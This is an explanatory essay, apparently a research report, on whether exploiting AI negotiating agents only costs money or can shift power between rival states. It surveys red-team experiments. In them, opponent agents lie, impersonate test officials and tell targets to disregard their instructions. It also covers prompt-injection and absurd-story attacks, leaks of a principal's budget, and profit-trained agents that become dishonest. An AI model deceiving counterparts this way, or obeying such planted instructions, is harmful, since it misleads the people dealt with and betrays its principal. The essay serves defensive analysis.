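# When exploitation of AI agents shifts power instead of merely causing losses

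## What it means to exploit an AI agent, and why the losses are usually thought bounded

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as bargaining or buying, on behalf of a person, firm or government, called its principal. Suppose a defence ministry uses an agent to buy radio equipment, and one of the suppliers has ties to a rival state. Over a few dozen messages, and without breaking into any system, the supplier asks harmless-looking questions about delivery, learns that the ministry faces a deadline in March, invents a shortage of components, and closes the deal at a price well above a competitor's quote. The ministry now holds a contract that an official with all the facts would have turned down, and the rival state has a richer supplier and a rough idea of the ministry's schedule.

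The ministry is invented, but companies already delegate in this way. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that other vendors manage procurement negotiations for Boeing and BP. These agents run on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots.

### Exploitation and exploitability

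Exploitation means getting an agent to accept terms, or to give up things, that its informed principal would have refused. Suppose the radios are worth 100 to the ministry and cost the supplier 60 to make (in millions), and the agent agrees to pay 95. A party's surplus is what it gains from a deal compared with having no deal. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) writes this as $v - p$ for a buyer who values the good at $v$ and pays $p$, and as $p - c$ for a seller with cost $c$; if no trade takes place, both get zero. The ministry therefore gains 5 and the supplier 35. An informed ministry with no alternative might still sign. But the competing firm had quoted 85, so the ministry could have walked away and gained 15. That 15 is its outside option, which is what a party gets if bargaining fails. The contract leaves the ministry 10 worse off than its outside option,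 so the supplier has exploited the agent that signed.

An outside option matters even when nobody uses it. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call it the disagreement value in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. One of the bargaining rules they list is John Nash's, which picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement values. Without a second quote, that product is $(100-p)(p-60)$, which is largest at a price of 80. With the quote of 85, it becomes $(85-p)(p-60)$, and the price falls to 72.5. Leverage is the ability to get better terms because one's own outside option is better or the other side's is worse. An agent can lose leverage before anyone names a price, either by forgetting the second quote or by letting the supplier persuade it to doubt that the other firm can deliver.

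*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an opponent can exploit a principal through its agent. In the first, leakage, the agent is allowed to use everything the principal told it, including private details such as a budget ceiling or a deadline, and the opponent works out those details from the agent's replies. During a rental negotiation, for instance, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints. In the second, the agent absorbs planted material, such as a fabricated endorsement or a false claim of urgency, and bases its decision on that instead of on the evidence its principal authorised. Leakage is awkward for developers because the damaging reply can be honest. If a seller asks how flexible the buyer is on price and the agent answers candidly, the buyer may pay more. Training a model to be helpful, harmless and honest therefore doesn't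 settle whom it should help. Huang and colleagues assume an opponent who starts out knowing nothing about the principal's private record. A supplier backed by a state's intelligence service may start out knowing much more, and could combine a small leak with what it already has.

Philosophers also use "exploitation" in a narrower, technical sense, for agents whose preferences let a trader drain their resources through a series of exchanges, each of which they accept. The Global Priorities Institute points out that an agent immune to this can still lose to someone who knows the stock market better. The ministry has this more ordinary kind of problem.

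Exploitability is a property of the agent, and it comes in degrees. It is how much an adaptive opponent can gain from the agent beyond what ordinary play would yield. Write $\pi$ for the agent's fixed way of behaving, $\phi_0$ for an ordinary opponent and $s_{\text{att}}$ for the opponent's surplus. Then exploitability is

$$\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[s_{\text{att}}(\phi,\pi)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[s_{\text{att}}(\phi_0,\pi)\right].$$

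To estimate the first term, Wang and colleagues run an automated search. A program rewrites the opponent's instructions in several ways, plays each version against the agent, keeps those that earned the most on average, and repeats. It selects only for profit, with no list of forbidden tricks and no judge to label them. The search can miss the best attack, so the resulting figure is a lower bound on what a cleverer opponent might extract. The figure also counts aggressive but honest haggling together with lies, so some of it comes from tactics that an informed principal would have tolerated.

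The extreme case is the naive agent, which cooperates or trusts without checking whether the other side deserves it. People seem willing to take advantage of such an agent. LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, which summarises a study in the journal *iScience*, reports that participants expected artificial agents to be as cooperative as humans, but returned their benevolence less often and exploited them more than they did humans.

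### Why low exploitability is not simply a virtue

An agent that nobody can exploit can still do badly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The only strictly unexploitable player in this game is one that always defects, and two such players always end up defecting against each other.

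Stastny and colleagues find a subtler version among agents that are trying to be fair. In their smallest example, two agents can settle on payoffs of 4 and 1, which have the larger total, or 2 and 2, which are equal. Reasonable principals could train their agents on either standard, and agents with incompatible standards fail to agree and get nothing. An agent that accepts both standards avoids this breakdown, but a more stubborn counterpart can exploit its flexibility by insisting on one of them. They conclude that there is a basic tradeoff between robust cooperation and resistance to exploitation, which better training of the same kind would not remove.

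The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, by Cecilia Elena Tilli, lists the properties that matter for predicting how AI agents will fare with one another. The list came out of a 2025 workshop and has five clusters: basic motives, modelling of oneself and others, communication and commitments, behaviour towards norms, and strategic intelligence. Exploitability is in the strategic cluster, next to goal-directedness and the ability to find deals that benefit everyone. The entry covers how hard it is for other agents to exploit an agent, and whether that agent protects itself or penalizes those who try. Tilli does not claim that any listed property is desirable, since that depends on the agent's other properties and on where it is deployed. She also notes that the properties are entangled. For example, exploitability may depend heavily on what an agent assumes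 by default about strangers, a separate entry under modelling others. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a later version of the proposal, separates individual properties, which can be observed in isolation, from interactive ones, which appear only in relation to other agents. Exploitability as defined above has to be interactive, because how exploitable an agent is depends on its opponent.

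Tilli adds that some behaviours strongly tied to multi-agent risk are unlikely to arise until agents become more consistently goal-directed and less exploitable. So a fall in exploitability could help the ministry's budget while also being a sign that agents are becoming capable of more dangerous strategy. In its guidance on research proposals, the Cooperative AI Foundation seeks a middle course, in which agents' tendencies promote mutually beneficial outcomes even when "exploiter agents" are present.

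### Three situations that people run together

The phrase "exploiting AI" covers at least three different events, and the ministry could suffer any of them.

In the opening case, the supplier exploits the ministry's agent by deceiving it, and the ministry the agent works for bears the loss. The supplier causes this loss through powers the ministry chose to delegate to the agent.

Now suppose the supplier tricks a software company's coding assistant into probing the ministry's network. The supplier has again deceived an AI system, but the assistant's principal is the software company, and the injured party is the ministry, which never delegated anything to the assistant. Or suppose the supplier runs its own model to write convincing emails to procurement officials. In that case the model does what its operator wants, and the supplier deceives the officials rather than an AI system. *Multi-Agent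 Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction, listing vulnerable AI agents and social engineering at scale as separate security problems.

The distinction affects which remedies work and which evidence is relevant. Making a purchasing agent better at guarding its deadline does nothing about emails to officials. A record of AI-assisted hacking is weak evidence about whether purchasing agents give away good terms, though it may help show how a rival can use what it takes. Both the claim that losses are bounded and the challenge to it concern agents exploited against their own principals.

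### Bad deals and open conflict

On the usual view, losses from exploitation differ in kind from those of open conflict. A bad contract moves value from one party to another, whereas conflict destroys value, some of it permanently. The contract can give away no more than the agent has authority over. It also leaves a written record, so an auditor can compare it with other quotes, the ministry can decline to renew it, and engineers can fix or replace the agent. Companies that use purchasing agents today commonly surround them with approval rules, cost databases and human sign-off, which Liang and Xu removed to see the underlying behaviour.

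The formal definitions draw the line in much the same place. Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome, in a setting of partly shared and partly opposed interests, that is off the Pareto frontier, meaning that some other outcome would make at least one party better off and none worse off. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, calls conflict costly when there is an outcome that all the parties prefer to the one they got. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across the board.)

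The radio example can illustrate these definitions with numbers. Without the competing firm, both sides get zero if they make no deal. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) provides a model of conflict in which two sides fight over a stake worth $d$. One wins with probability $q$ and the other with probability $1-q$, and each pays a cost $k$, so their expected payoffs are $qd-k$ and $(1-q)d-k$. In this example, the stake is worth 40, the same as the total gain from the radio deal, the odds are even, and fighting costs each side 30.

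| Outcome | Ministry | Rival's supplier, or the rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deal at a price of 80 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Deal at a price of 95 | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Deal at a price of 110 | −10 | 50 | 40 |
| Fight over a stake of 40 | −10 | −10 | −20 |

The price doesn't affect the total. None of the three deals is a conflict under either definition, because any change in price that helps the ministry hurts the supplier. This holds even at 110, where the ministry would have done better with no deal. The weakest models in Liang and Xu's negotiations made this kind of mistake 19.2% of the time. The fight is a conflict, because both sides would have preferred to split the stake. The agent's spending limit caps the damage from a bad price, but $k$ has no cap in the model, and between states with modern weapons it could be many times the value of the stake.

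The distinction between bad deals and conflict is less clear in practice. Hammond and colleagues count lawsuits and overfishing as conflict, though most lawsuits are not catastrophes. Bargaining can also waste value without any conflict. Liang and Xu's agents took 2.98 rounds on average to agree, compared with the 1.25 recommended in theory. When the experimenters made delay costly, it used up 21–34% of the surplus that an ideal negotiation would have produced (they treat that cost as a stress test, not an estimate of what firms lose). The contrast is therefore best read as a comparison of worst cases, since recovery from the worst conflict may be impossible, while even the worst deal only leaves a large bill.

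If flexible agents risk exploitation and rigid ones risk breakdown, and only breakdown can lead to catastrophe, then a cautious designer should lean towards flexibility and accept occasional exploitation. Clifton's 2020 agenda gives catastrophe more weight as AI advances, because the losses from failed bargaining may grow massively with the parties' capabilities. Researchers at his organisation, the Center on Long-Term Risk, work mainly on catastrophic conflict. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, for instance, Taylor wants to track the properties of AI systems that make such conflict more likely. But they also consider the loss of bargaining power. The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends a family of methods called safe Pareto improvements partly because they can reduce the losses from conflict "without shifting bargaining power", which suggests that its researchers think such shifts can do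 harm.

### What would have to be true for the contrast to fail

Look again at the last two rows of the table. The ministry ends up at −10 in both. What differs is the other side's position, at 50 after the bad deal and −10 after the fight. Someone who adds up the payoffs will find the bad deal far less harmful. Someone worried about how strong the rival will be next year may not, because the bad deal puts the rival 60 ahead and the fight leaves the two level. The challenge to the usual view starts from this second reading. It holds that exploitation could produce a shift of power, a lasting change in relative leverage as distinct from a one-time loss of wealth, if five conditions hold together:

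1. Exploitation is systematic. The supplier can get poor terms from the agent again and again, or from many agents like it, and did not just have a lucky afternoon.
2. The gains convert into leverage. Extra profit, or knowledge of the ministry's deadlines, improves the rival's outside option or worsens the ministry's.
3. The gains reach one adversary, instead of spreading over thousands of unconnected sellers who each get a little richer.
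4. They compound, so that each gain makes the next one larger or easier to obtain.
5. Nobody corrects the problem in time, whether by noticing the pattern, replacing the agent or recovering what it gave away.

How early is early enough depends on how fast the advantage compounds. If the rival's advantage doubles every few years, an annual audit that leads to a replacement agent may be soon enough. If the supplier can use what it learned in a morning negotiation to do better in another that afternoon, most of the advantage could change hands before the annual audit takes place.

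## How much AI agents have been made to give away in experiments

The first of the five conditions for a shift of power is that exploitation is systematic. Researchers have looked for this in simplified bargaining games, in simulated shops and, in one case, in a market where people traded their own belongings. In nearly all the experiments, some agents gave away value that a better negotiator would have kept. The amounts range from a few dollars on a second-hand item to more than the whole gain from a deal. Some of the largest losses came when researchers let the opponent practise on its target first.

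### An opponent that practises

Wang and colleagues came closest to testing a determined supplier, by running an automated search for the instructions that earned the opponent the most profit. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played the opponent against six target models, one of them another copy of GPT-5.2. The search tried about a dozen new versions of the instructions in each of five rounds, or roughly 60 in total. The researchers then played the original opponent and the best version against each target, 20 times each.

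In one version of ultimatum bargaining, two players have ten turns to divide 100 units. Each bears a private cost of 30 units only if they reach a deal, so a player who receives 50 units has a surplus of 20. If the talks fail, both get zero. The two costs total 60 units, so every deal leaves 40 units of surplus to share.

Before the search, the opponent earned a little over 20 on average, about half of what was available. Afterwards it earned much more:

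| Target model | Opponent's mean surplus before the search | Opponent's mean surplus after | Target's mean surplus after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 |

All six targets did worse on average than if they had refused every offer. The opponent took more than the whole surplus from five of them, by also taking units that the target needed to cover its own cost. GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, ended up with 5 units from a deal that cost it 30, apparently in all 20 games, since the confidence interval around the result has no width. (The paper labels these intervals as ranges for the increase, but the numbers only make sense as ranges for the opponent's final surplus.)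 A target can lose at most 30 units in this game, a limit that depends on how much it can spend, not on how much the deal is worth.

GPT-5.2 lost about 13 units per game on average, even though its opponent's average of 39.10, just under 40, could suggest that it broke even. The two sides' averages add up to 26, not 40, and the simplest explanation is that 7 of the 20 games ended without a deal. If so, GPT-5.2 would have lost about 20 units per deal in the other 13, more than MiniMax-M2.5 lost, and walking away about a third of the time would have limited its overall loss.

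The pattern holds in the other three games, though less starkly. In one, the target sells a day's rental of a graphics processor that costs 40 to provide and is worth 80 to the buyer. GPT-OSS-120B sold it for about 20, and only GPT-5.2 kept the opponent's average below the full surplus of 40. In another, two players can fund a public project that costs 100 and is worth 70 to each of them. GPT-OSS-120B paid the entire 100 while the opponent paid nothing. Against Kimi-K2, the opponent's average rose only from 19.75 to 30. The last game is a sealed-bid auction for an item that both bidders value at 30. Against GPT-OSS-120B, the opponent earned 29.15 on average, so it nearly always won and paid less than 1. In this game the target loses an item it could have won, but no money. Each condition had only twenty games, but most of these differences are far too large to be chance.

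A test without a practising opponent could easily have missed the problem. In Liang and Xu's experiment, a group of flagship models that included the same GPT-5.2 negotiated supply contracts with copies of themselves and accepted a loss-making contract in 0.0% of cases. The comparison is imperfect because the games differ and because Liang and Xu explicitly told their agents to reject deals that lose money, whereas Wang and colleagues only told theirs to maximise their own payoff.

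The opponent got these results partly by haggling. It opened with extreme offers, claimed to be in a hurry, and asked for the other side's lowest price. It also lied, posing as an official in charge of the test, inventing rules that made its own offer the default, and misdescribing how the game computed payoffs. Wang and colleagues conclude that it relied mainly on negotiating tactics and not on prompt injection, which means planting text that an agent mistakes for instructions it has to obey. Their own examples fit this conclusion only loosely. They sort the opponent's messages in ultimatum bargaining into six groups, and in the sample messages for three of those groups, the opponent orders the target to disregard earlier instructions.

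An AI agent can give away value because it was outbargained or because it was deceived. An outbargained agent understands the situation and still settles for a small share, while a deceived agent agrees because it believes something false. A system that checks the other side's claims would help only with deception. Profit alone can't separate the two, but the size of the loss offers a clue. An agent that understood the rules would not pay 100 for something worth 70 to it, however hard the other side haggled, so a result below zero points to deception or a mistake. A small positive share can come from weak bargaining alone.

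### Losing to a better bargainer

The cleanest evidence on bargaining strength comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a market for second-hand goods among its own staff. In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and had its model Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then traded for them on the office chat system without human approval. Four versions ran in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead.

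For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are roughly 13% and 12% of the mean price, which was $20.05; the median was $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. In one case, a participant's agent paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic cautions that agents chose their own trading partners, so some of the gap may come from Opus finding better opportunities rather than haggling better.

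The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, and the averages were 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. The ranking is weaker evidence than the ratings that people didn't notice, because it leans in the direction one would expect if they did, and a sample of 28 could easily miss a moderate effect. The participants were also volunteers at an AI company trading with colleagues. Physical goods changed hands only on the terms of an all-Opus market, so nobody lost money to a stronger agent, although participants didn't know which market was real until after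 the survey.

Telling a weak agent to be tough apparently did not make up for its weakness. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on either selling or buying once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set.

The sums are larger in an earlier simulation by Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*. Nine models haggled over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses, with budgets ranging from generous to impossibly low. DeepSeek-R1 served as the strong bargainer. When it bought from a weaker model, the price was 9.5% lower on average than when it bought from a copy of itself, and 14.13% lower when the seller was GPT-3.5, the weakest model. Weak buyers paid only about 2% extra. The paper calls the sellers' shortfalls lost earnings, but it calculates them from sale prices. A seller's costs don't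 fall with its price, so its profit must have dropped by a larger percentage. The figures come from the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. Their average price was above $1.4 million, so the most expensive items dominate the results.

Zhu and colleagues told the buyers not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but many revealed it as soon as the seller asked, and the seller then quoted a price close to that figure. Some buyers ended up paying more than the list price. Buyers with larger budgets also bargained less, even when they hadn't revealed them. Average discounts differed by almost 9 percentage points across budget levels, because a well-funded agent tended to accept the first price it could afford. If that carries over to procurement, an agent buying for a ministry with a generous budget would bargain less than one with a tight budget.

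An adversary may care more about how predictable such losses are than how large they are. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, none of them designed to exploit the others. Between models from the same company, the stronger one got the better deal. GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931 when selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which made $680 when selling to GPT-5.2. Between models from different companies, capability was a poor predictor of who did better. Alibaba's flagship Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% of the surplus when it sold to the other two companies' flagships, and 21.0% when the buyer was Google's Gemini-3-Pro. When two companies' models swapped roles as buyer and seller, the split changed by 7 to 18 percentage points. A supplier who knows which model a ministry uses can therefore guess who will tend to get more of the surplus, and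 can apply the same guess to every ministry that uses that model.

These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, from May 2026, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models as buyers against a seller running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The buyers closed nearly every deal but gave the seller virtually all of the surplus. Three of the buyers, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, bargained diligently by the benchmark's standard and still got poor results in roughly 90% of tasks.

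Gemini 3 Flash did no better than the others even though it was facing a copy of itself, so a gap in ability can't explain the result. In Liang and Xu's contracts, the same model split the surplus with its copy almost evenly. The difference may lie in the information the buyer has. Liang and Xu tell both sides the seller's production cost. In the Microsoft benchmark, the buyer isn't told the seller's lowest price, and the seller always opens with a price higher than the buyer is willing to pay. Real procurement is usually more like the Microsoft benchmark.

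### Losing to a false story

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers also studied outright manipulation, using a simulated economy in which some AI agents shop for customers and others represent restaurants or building contractors. When the businesses were honest and the search function showed only the three best matches, shopping agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. The agents did worse with more options. In one version of the market, showing 100 search results instead of three reduced customers' total gains by 4.3% for GPT-4o and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

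The researchers then gave some of the businesses dishonest descriptions, with fake awards, fabricated reviews, scare stories about competitors, or prompt injections. Smaller models such as GPT-4o and Qwen3-4b were very vulnerable to prompt injection, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. But a business in this market might win sales without lying, just by answering first, because Microsoft Research reports that shopping agents accepted the first proposal they received up to 93% of the time.

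Agents that are nearly immune to known attacks may still be vulnerable to unfamiliar ones. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, May 2026) describes a way to mass-produce arguments that no human tester would think of. The researchers had a language model turn each of 2,500 Wikipedia articles, on subjects from Soviet history to climate science, into about a dozen bargaining strategies. Many are absurd. A buyer might cite a treaty that doesn't exist, or claim that a technical fault prevents it from paying more. Buyers running on GPT-5 then tried these strategies on sellers of coffee beans. The beans were worth $4 each to the seller and $8 each to the buyer, so a seller that accepted less than $4 had made a mistake.

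When GPT-5 played 1,000 rounds against itself without the strategies, neither side made a loss. With them, GPT-5 as a seller took a loss in 0.5% of rounds, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2%, and the small model Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. The researchers explain that companies train models to resist the manipulation that works on people, so models haven't learned how to respond to a story that people would dismiss as ridiculous. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted the earlier attacks, was not among the sellers in these results, so they don't show whether its resistance extends to strange arguments.

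The half-percent figure is an average over a huge pool of mostly useless strategies, so it may understate the risk from a real supplier, who would discard the strategies that failed and reuse the few that worked. Wang and colleagues' search does roughly this. The post gives no success rate for the best strategies when a buyer repeats them, which one would want in order to judge whether exploitation can be systematic. Deception may not explain all of the figure for Qwen3-4B, because weak models also lose money without any trickery. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, GPT-4o-mini took part in loss-making contracts 36.2% of the time while negotiating with a copy of itself. Most of the loss-making contracts in that study arose because buyers overestimated what they would earn from the goods.

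*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) suggests that agents can learn to deceive without anyone intending it. It scores bargaining agents separately on profit, honesty and credulity, using a language model that knows all the facts as the judge. Training agents with rewards for bargaining profit made them stronger negotiators but less honest. When the researchers trained buyer and seller together, the result was aggressive bargaining that favoured the seller and produced less total value than the untrained agents had. Wang and colleagues' opponent also began to lie without being told to. A supplier could therefore end up with a dishonest agent just by rewarding it for good contracts.

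There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. Huang, Payne and colleagues recount how journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded an AI system that ran a vending machine to give away snacks and accept deals at a loss, partly by showing it forged documents. MIT Sloan (2026) notes that Maersk and Vodafone, like Walmart, already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, and that prompt injection proved highly effective in a large competition between AI negotiators. None of this shows that a supplier has cheated one of those companies' agents.

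### How far the repairs went

Wang and colleagues quickly reduced the losses in their experiments without retraining the models, which supports the view that losses from exploitation are bounded. They collected the games in which a target had lost money, had the target model summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules, and put this list at the top of the model's instructions. Against the same opponent in ultimatum bargaining, the targets went from average losses to average gains of between 1.55 (MiniMax-M2.5) and 9.30 (GPT-5.2). Average results also became positive in the rental and public-project games, and the opponent no longer won auctions for almost nothing.

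An even split would have given each target 20, though. With their new rules, the targets got more than they would have by walking away, but less than half of an even share. Either they still accepted small shares, or they had become so suspicious that they turned down good deals along with bad ones. The main test also used only the opponent whose tricks the rules describe. Wang and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that most repaired targets still resist the opponent after it practises again, though a minority need further rounds of repair. If a fuller test confirms this, it would be good news for defenders, since repairs require few resources.

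The Microsoft studies are less encouraging about written instructions. In *SocialReasoning-Bench*, researchers told some agents to consult every available source and press for the best outcome for their user. This improved GPT-5.4's result in price negotiations by 0.12 on a scale from 0 (the seller gets everything) to 1 (the buyer does), the largest gain of any model. GPT-4.1's result barely changed. Huang, Payne and colleagues add that rules protect only against manipulations their writer can imagine, and they designed their strange arguments to fall outside those. They propose generating such arguments before adversaries do, but had not yet tested whether agents can learn to resist them.

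A more dependable fix is to take part of the decision away from the language model. Liang and Xu recommend software that calculates each side's profit and blocks any contract that loses money, at least where a firm uses weaker models. In ultimatum bargaining, the software would only need to reject offers below 30 units. This kind of check would have prevented every result below zero in the table above, whatever the opponent said. For the ministry buying radios, a similar program would compare the price of 95 with the competing quote of 85 and block the contract.

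But such a check only stops an agent from doing worse than its outside option, so an opponent can still take nearly all of the surplus, 40 units at a time. The check also needs correct inputs. If the supplier persuades the ministry's staff or systems that the competing firm can't deliver, the quote of 85 drops out of the comparison and a price of 95 passes. A profit check therefore works well against arithmetic mistakes and crude deception about the rules of a game, less well against deception about the world, and not at all against weak bargaining.

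### What the designs leave out

None of these experiments tested the flagship models that AI companies released in the autumn of 2026. The newest models tested were GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Other recent papers don't fill this gap. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) compares older kinds of automated negotiator with nine openly available language models, but these have at most 70 billion parameters and are well short of the frontier. *TradeWar* (2026) has language models negotiate over trade, which is closer to bargaining between states, but the paper describes this as a stylised testbed and doesn't claim to predict real negotiations.

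It is hard to say whether better models would give away more or less. Newer agents will probably make fewer plain errors. In Liang and Xu's study, loss-making contracts were common in the weakest group of models but made up only 0.6% of contracts in the middle group. The outlook is less clear against an opponent that practises, because the opponent improves too. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the same model played both exploiter and target, and it lost 13.10 on average as the target. An advantage like the one in *Project Deal* depends on the difference between two agents, so it can persist however good both become.

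The experiments also leave out most of what surrounds a real purchasing agent. No manager has to approve unusual prices, and most designs give the agent no rival supplier to turn to. Wang and colleagues also kept their target fixed, whereas a real one might change while the opponent is still practising on it. These omissions make the measured losses larger than one would expect in a well-run procurement office. However, most designs also give the opponent no chance to refine its approach over many attempts, which lowers the measured losses. A state-backed supplier could practise in private on its own copy of the model if it knew which one the ministry used.

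The most important omission in these experiments, for studying shifts of power, is that gains from one negotiation don't increase the opponent's leverage in the next. An opponent that takes 65 units from GPT-OSS-120B starts the next game with the same private cost of 30 and the same outside option of zero, and so does its target. It can't use the profit to buy a better model, hold out longer or drive the target's other suppliers out of business. *SocialReasoning-Bench* also treats each negotiation as separate, and in *Project Deal* the sums were too small to change anybody's position.

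## When a loss becomes a shift of power

A loss is a shift of power if the adversary gets better terms in the next deal than it would have without the loss, and if paying the money back would not take that improvement away. If a refund would put both sides back where they were, the loss was only financial.

Take the ministry that paid 95 for radios worth 100 to it, from a supplier whose cost was 60, although another firm had quoted 85. A year later it needs a second batch, and this time a capable official who knows all the facts does the bargaining. Nash's bargaining rule gives a price for each of three situations:

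| The ministry's situation in the second year | What it gets if talks fail | Next price |
|---|---|---|
| The other firm still quotes 85 | 15 | 72.5 |
| The other firm has stopped making radios | 0 | 80 |
| The other firm has stopped, and the ministry's vehicles work only with this supplier's radios | −30 | 95 |

In the top row, the first contract has no effect on the second. The supplier has 22.5 more than it would have had at Nash's price, and a refund would settle the matter. In the middle row, the competitor shut its production line after losing the first order, and a refund wouldn't reopen it. In the bottom row, going without new radios would also cost the ministry 30 in idle vehicles, so the product of the two sides' gains becomes $(130-p)(p-60)$, which is largest at 95. The supplier once needed a trick to get that price, but now a well-informed official agrees to it without being deceived.

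The change also has to last. If another manufacturer could start production within a few months, the ministry might stretch its stocks and wait instead of paying the higher price.

### Wealth and leverage

Economists who study pressure between states use much the same idea. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, define power as the ability to get a foreign government or firm to do something it would otherwise not want to do. The target complies only if complying beats refusing. Suppose it gets $V_{\text{in}}$ if the relationship continues, before counting what the demand costs it, and $V_{\text{out}}$ if it refuses and the other side carries out its threat. The most it will give up is then

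$$V_{\text{in}}-V_{\text{out}}.$$

A threat lowers $V_{\text{out}}$, while a promised reward raises $V_{\text{in}}$. A rival with some control over the ministry's radios could demand technology or a change of policy instead of a higher price, and an auditor comparing prices would see nothing unusual.

Flows of money are a poor guide to who holds this kind of power. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) uses trade data for 80 economies and 50 industries to simulate cutting trade between each of the 3,160 pairs of countries. It measures power by comparing what the two sides lose. In the median pair, one country loses more than four times as much as the other, as a share of its own economic activity. Canada would lose about a tenth from a break with the United States, which would lose about one percent or less. The trade balance explains almost none of this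 difference. The United States runs large deficits with China but is still the more powerful side in the simulation, and erasing a pair's trade imbalance from the data hardly changes the result. Power depends instead on the size of each economy and how much of its production relies on trade it can't replace.

The model holds prices fixed and gives countries little time to adapt, so it describes the first months of a rupture better than the following years. Wealth still matters, because the same dollar loss hurts a larger economy less. But on this measure, a state that overpays a rival by a billion dollars loses little leverage unless the payment also changes what the state can replace.

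Relative and absolute losses can also differ. If the ministry overpays a neutral company by 10, it falls 10 further behind its rival, but if it overpays the rival's own supplier by 10, the gap widens by 20 because the rival's side gains what the ministry loses. A state can even lose leverage while gaining from every deal. Suppose the rival's supplier sells good radios at 65, year after year, until nobody else makes them. The ministry gains 35 each time, and software that blocks unprofitable contracts would approve every purchase. An informed principal might still refuse, because it would consider the terms it will face once there are no other suppliers.

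### What an agent can give away

Of the things an agent can hand over, money is the easiest to recover and the slowest to become leverage. It becomes leverage soonest when the recipient was short of money. Suppose the radio supplier has no competitor, but would have to sell its factory at a loss of 20 if the talks failed. Nash's rule then gives a price of 70. If last year's overpayment lets the supplier keep the factory even without a deal, the price rises to 80. A refund before the next talks would reverse the increase. Money can also buy things that remain after it is spent, as when stolen cryptocurrency funds weapons. In James Fearon's model of bargaining between states, a gain in resources can directly improve the next bargain.

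The recipient's need matters just as much when a state threatens to withhold money. During the Suez crisis of 1956, as Clayton and colleagues recount, the United States threatened to withdraw support for Britain's currency reserves while the pound was under attack, and Britain agreed to pull its troops out of the canal zone. The same threat would have put little pressure on a country with ample reserves.

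Confidential information gives an adversary an advantage faster. A buyer's reservation price is the most it would pay, and a seller who knows it can ask for slightly less and refuse to move. The leak lets the seller take more of the existing surplus without changing either side's outside option. A leak can't be undone, but many secrets lose their value over time. Knowing the ministry's March deadline is useless in April, and a new budget brings a new price ceiling. A leak does lasting damage when the adversary uses it to change the outside options, for instance by learning which small firm is the ministry's only fallback and buying that firm.

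Access, such as a password or permission to read files, gives an adversary a continuing supply of secrets. The ministry can cancel a password within minutes of noticing the problem, but the adversary keeps whatever it has already copied. Access at a central point, or hub, in a network is far more useful. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026), a paper that models pressure between states, reviews an argument that whoever controls such a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). An agent that moved a ministry's payments or data storage to a company under a rival's control would give the rival both abilities, even if the ministry got a good price.

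A long-term commitment gives the other party leverage by removing alternatives in advance. A buyer bound by a ten-year exclusive contract can't use a competitor's quote, however low it is. Within one country, a court may cancel a contract that someone obtained by fraud, but Clayton and colleagues note that there is little or no legal enforcement between states. That makes it harder for a state to recover what it signed away, but also easier for it to break the agreement. Whether it can get out then depends mainly on how much retaliation and lost trust would follow.

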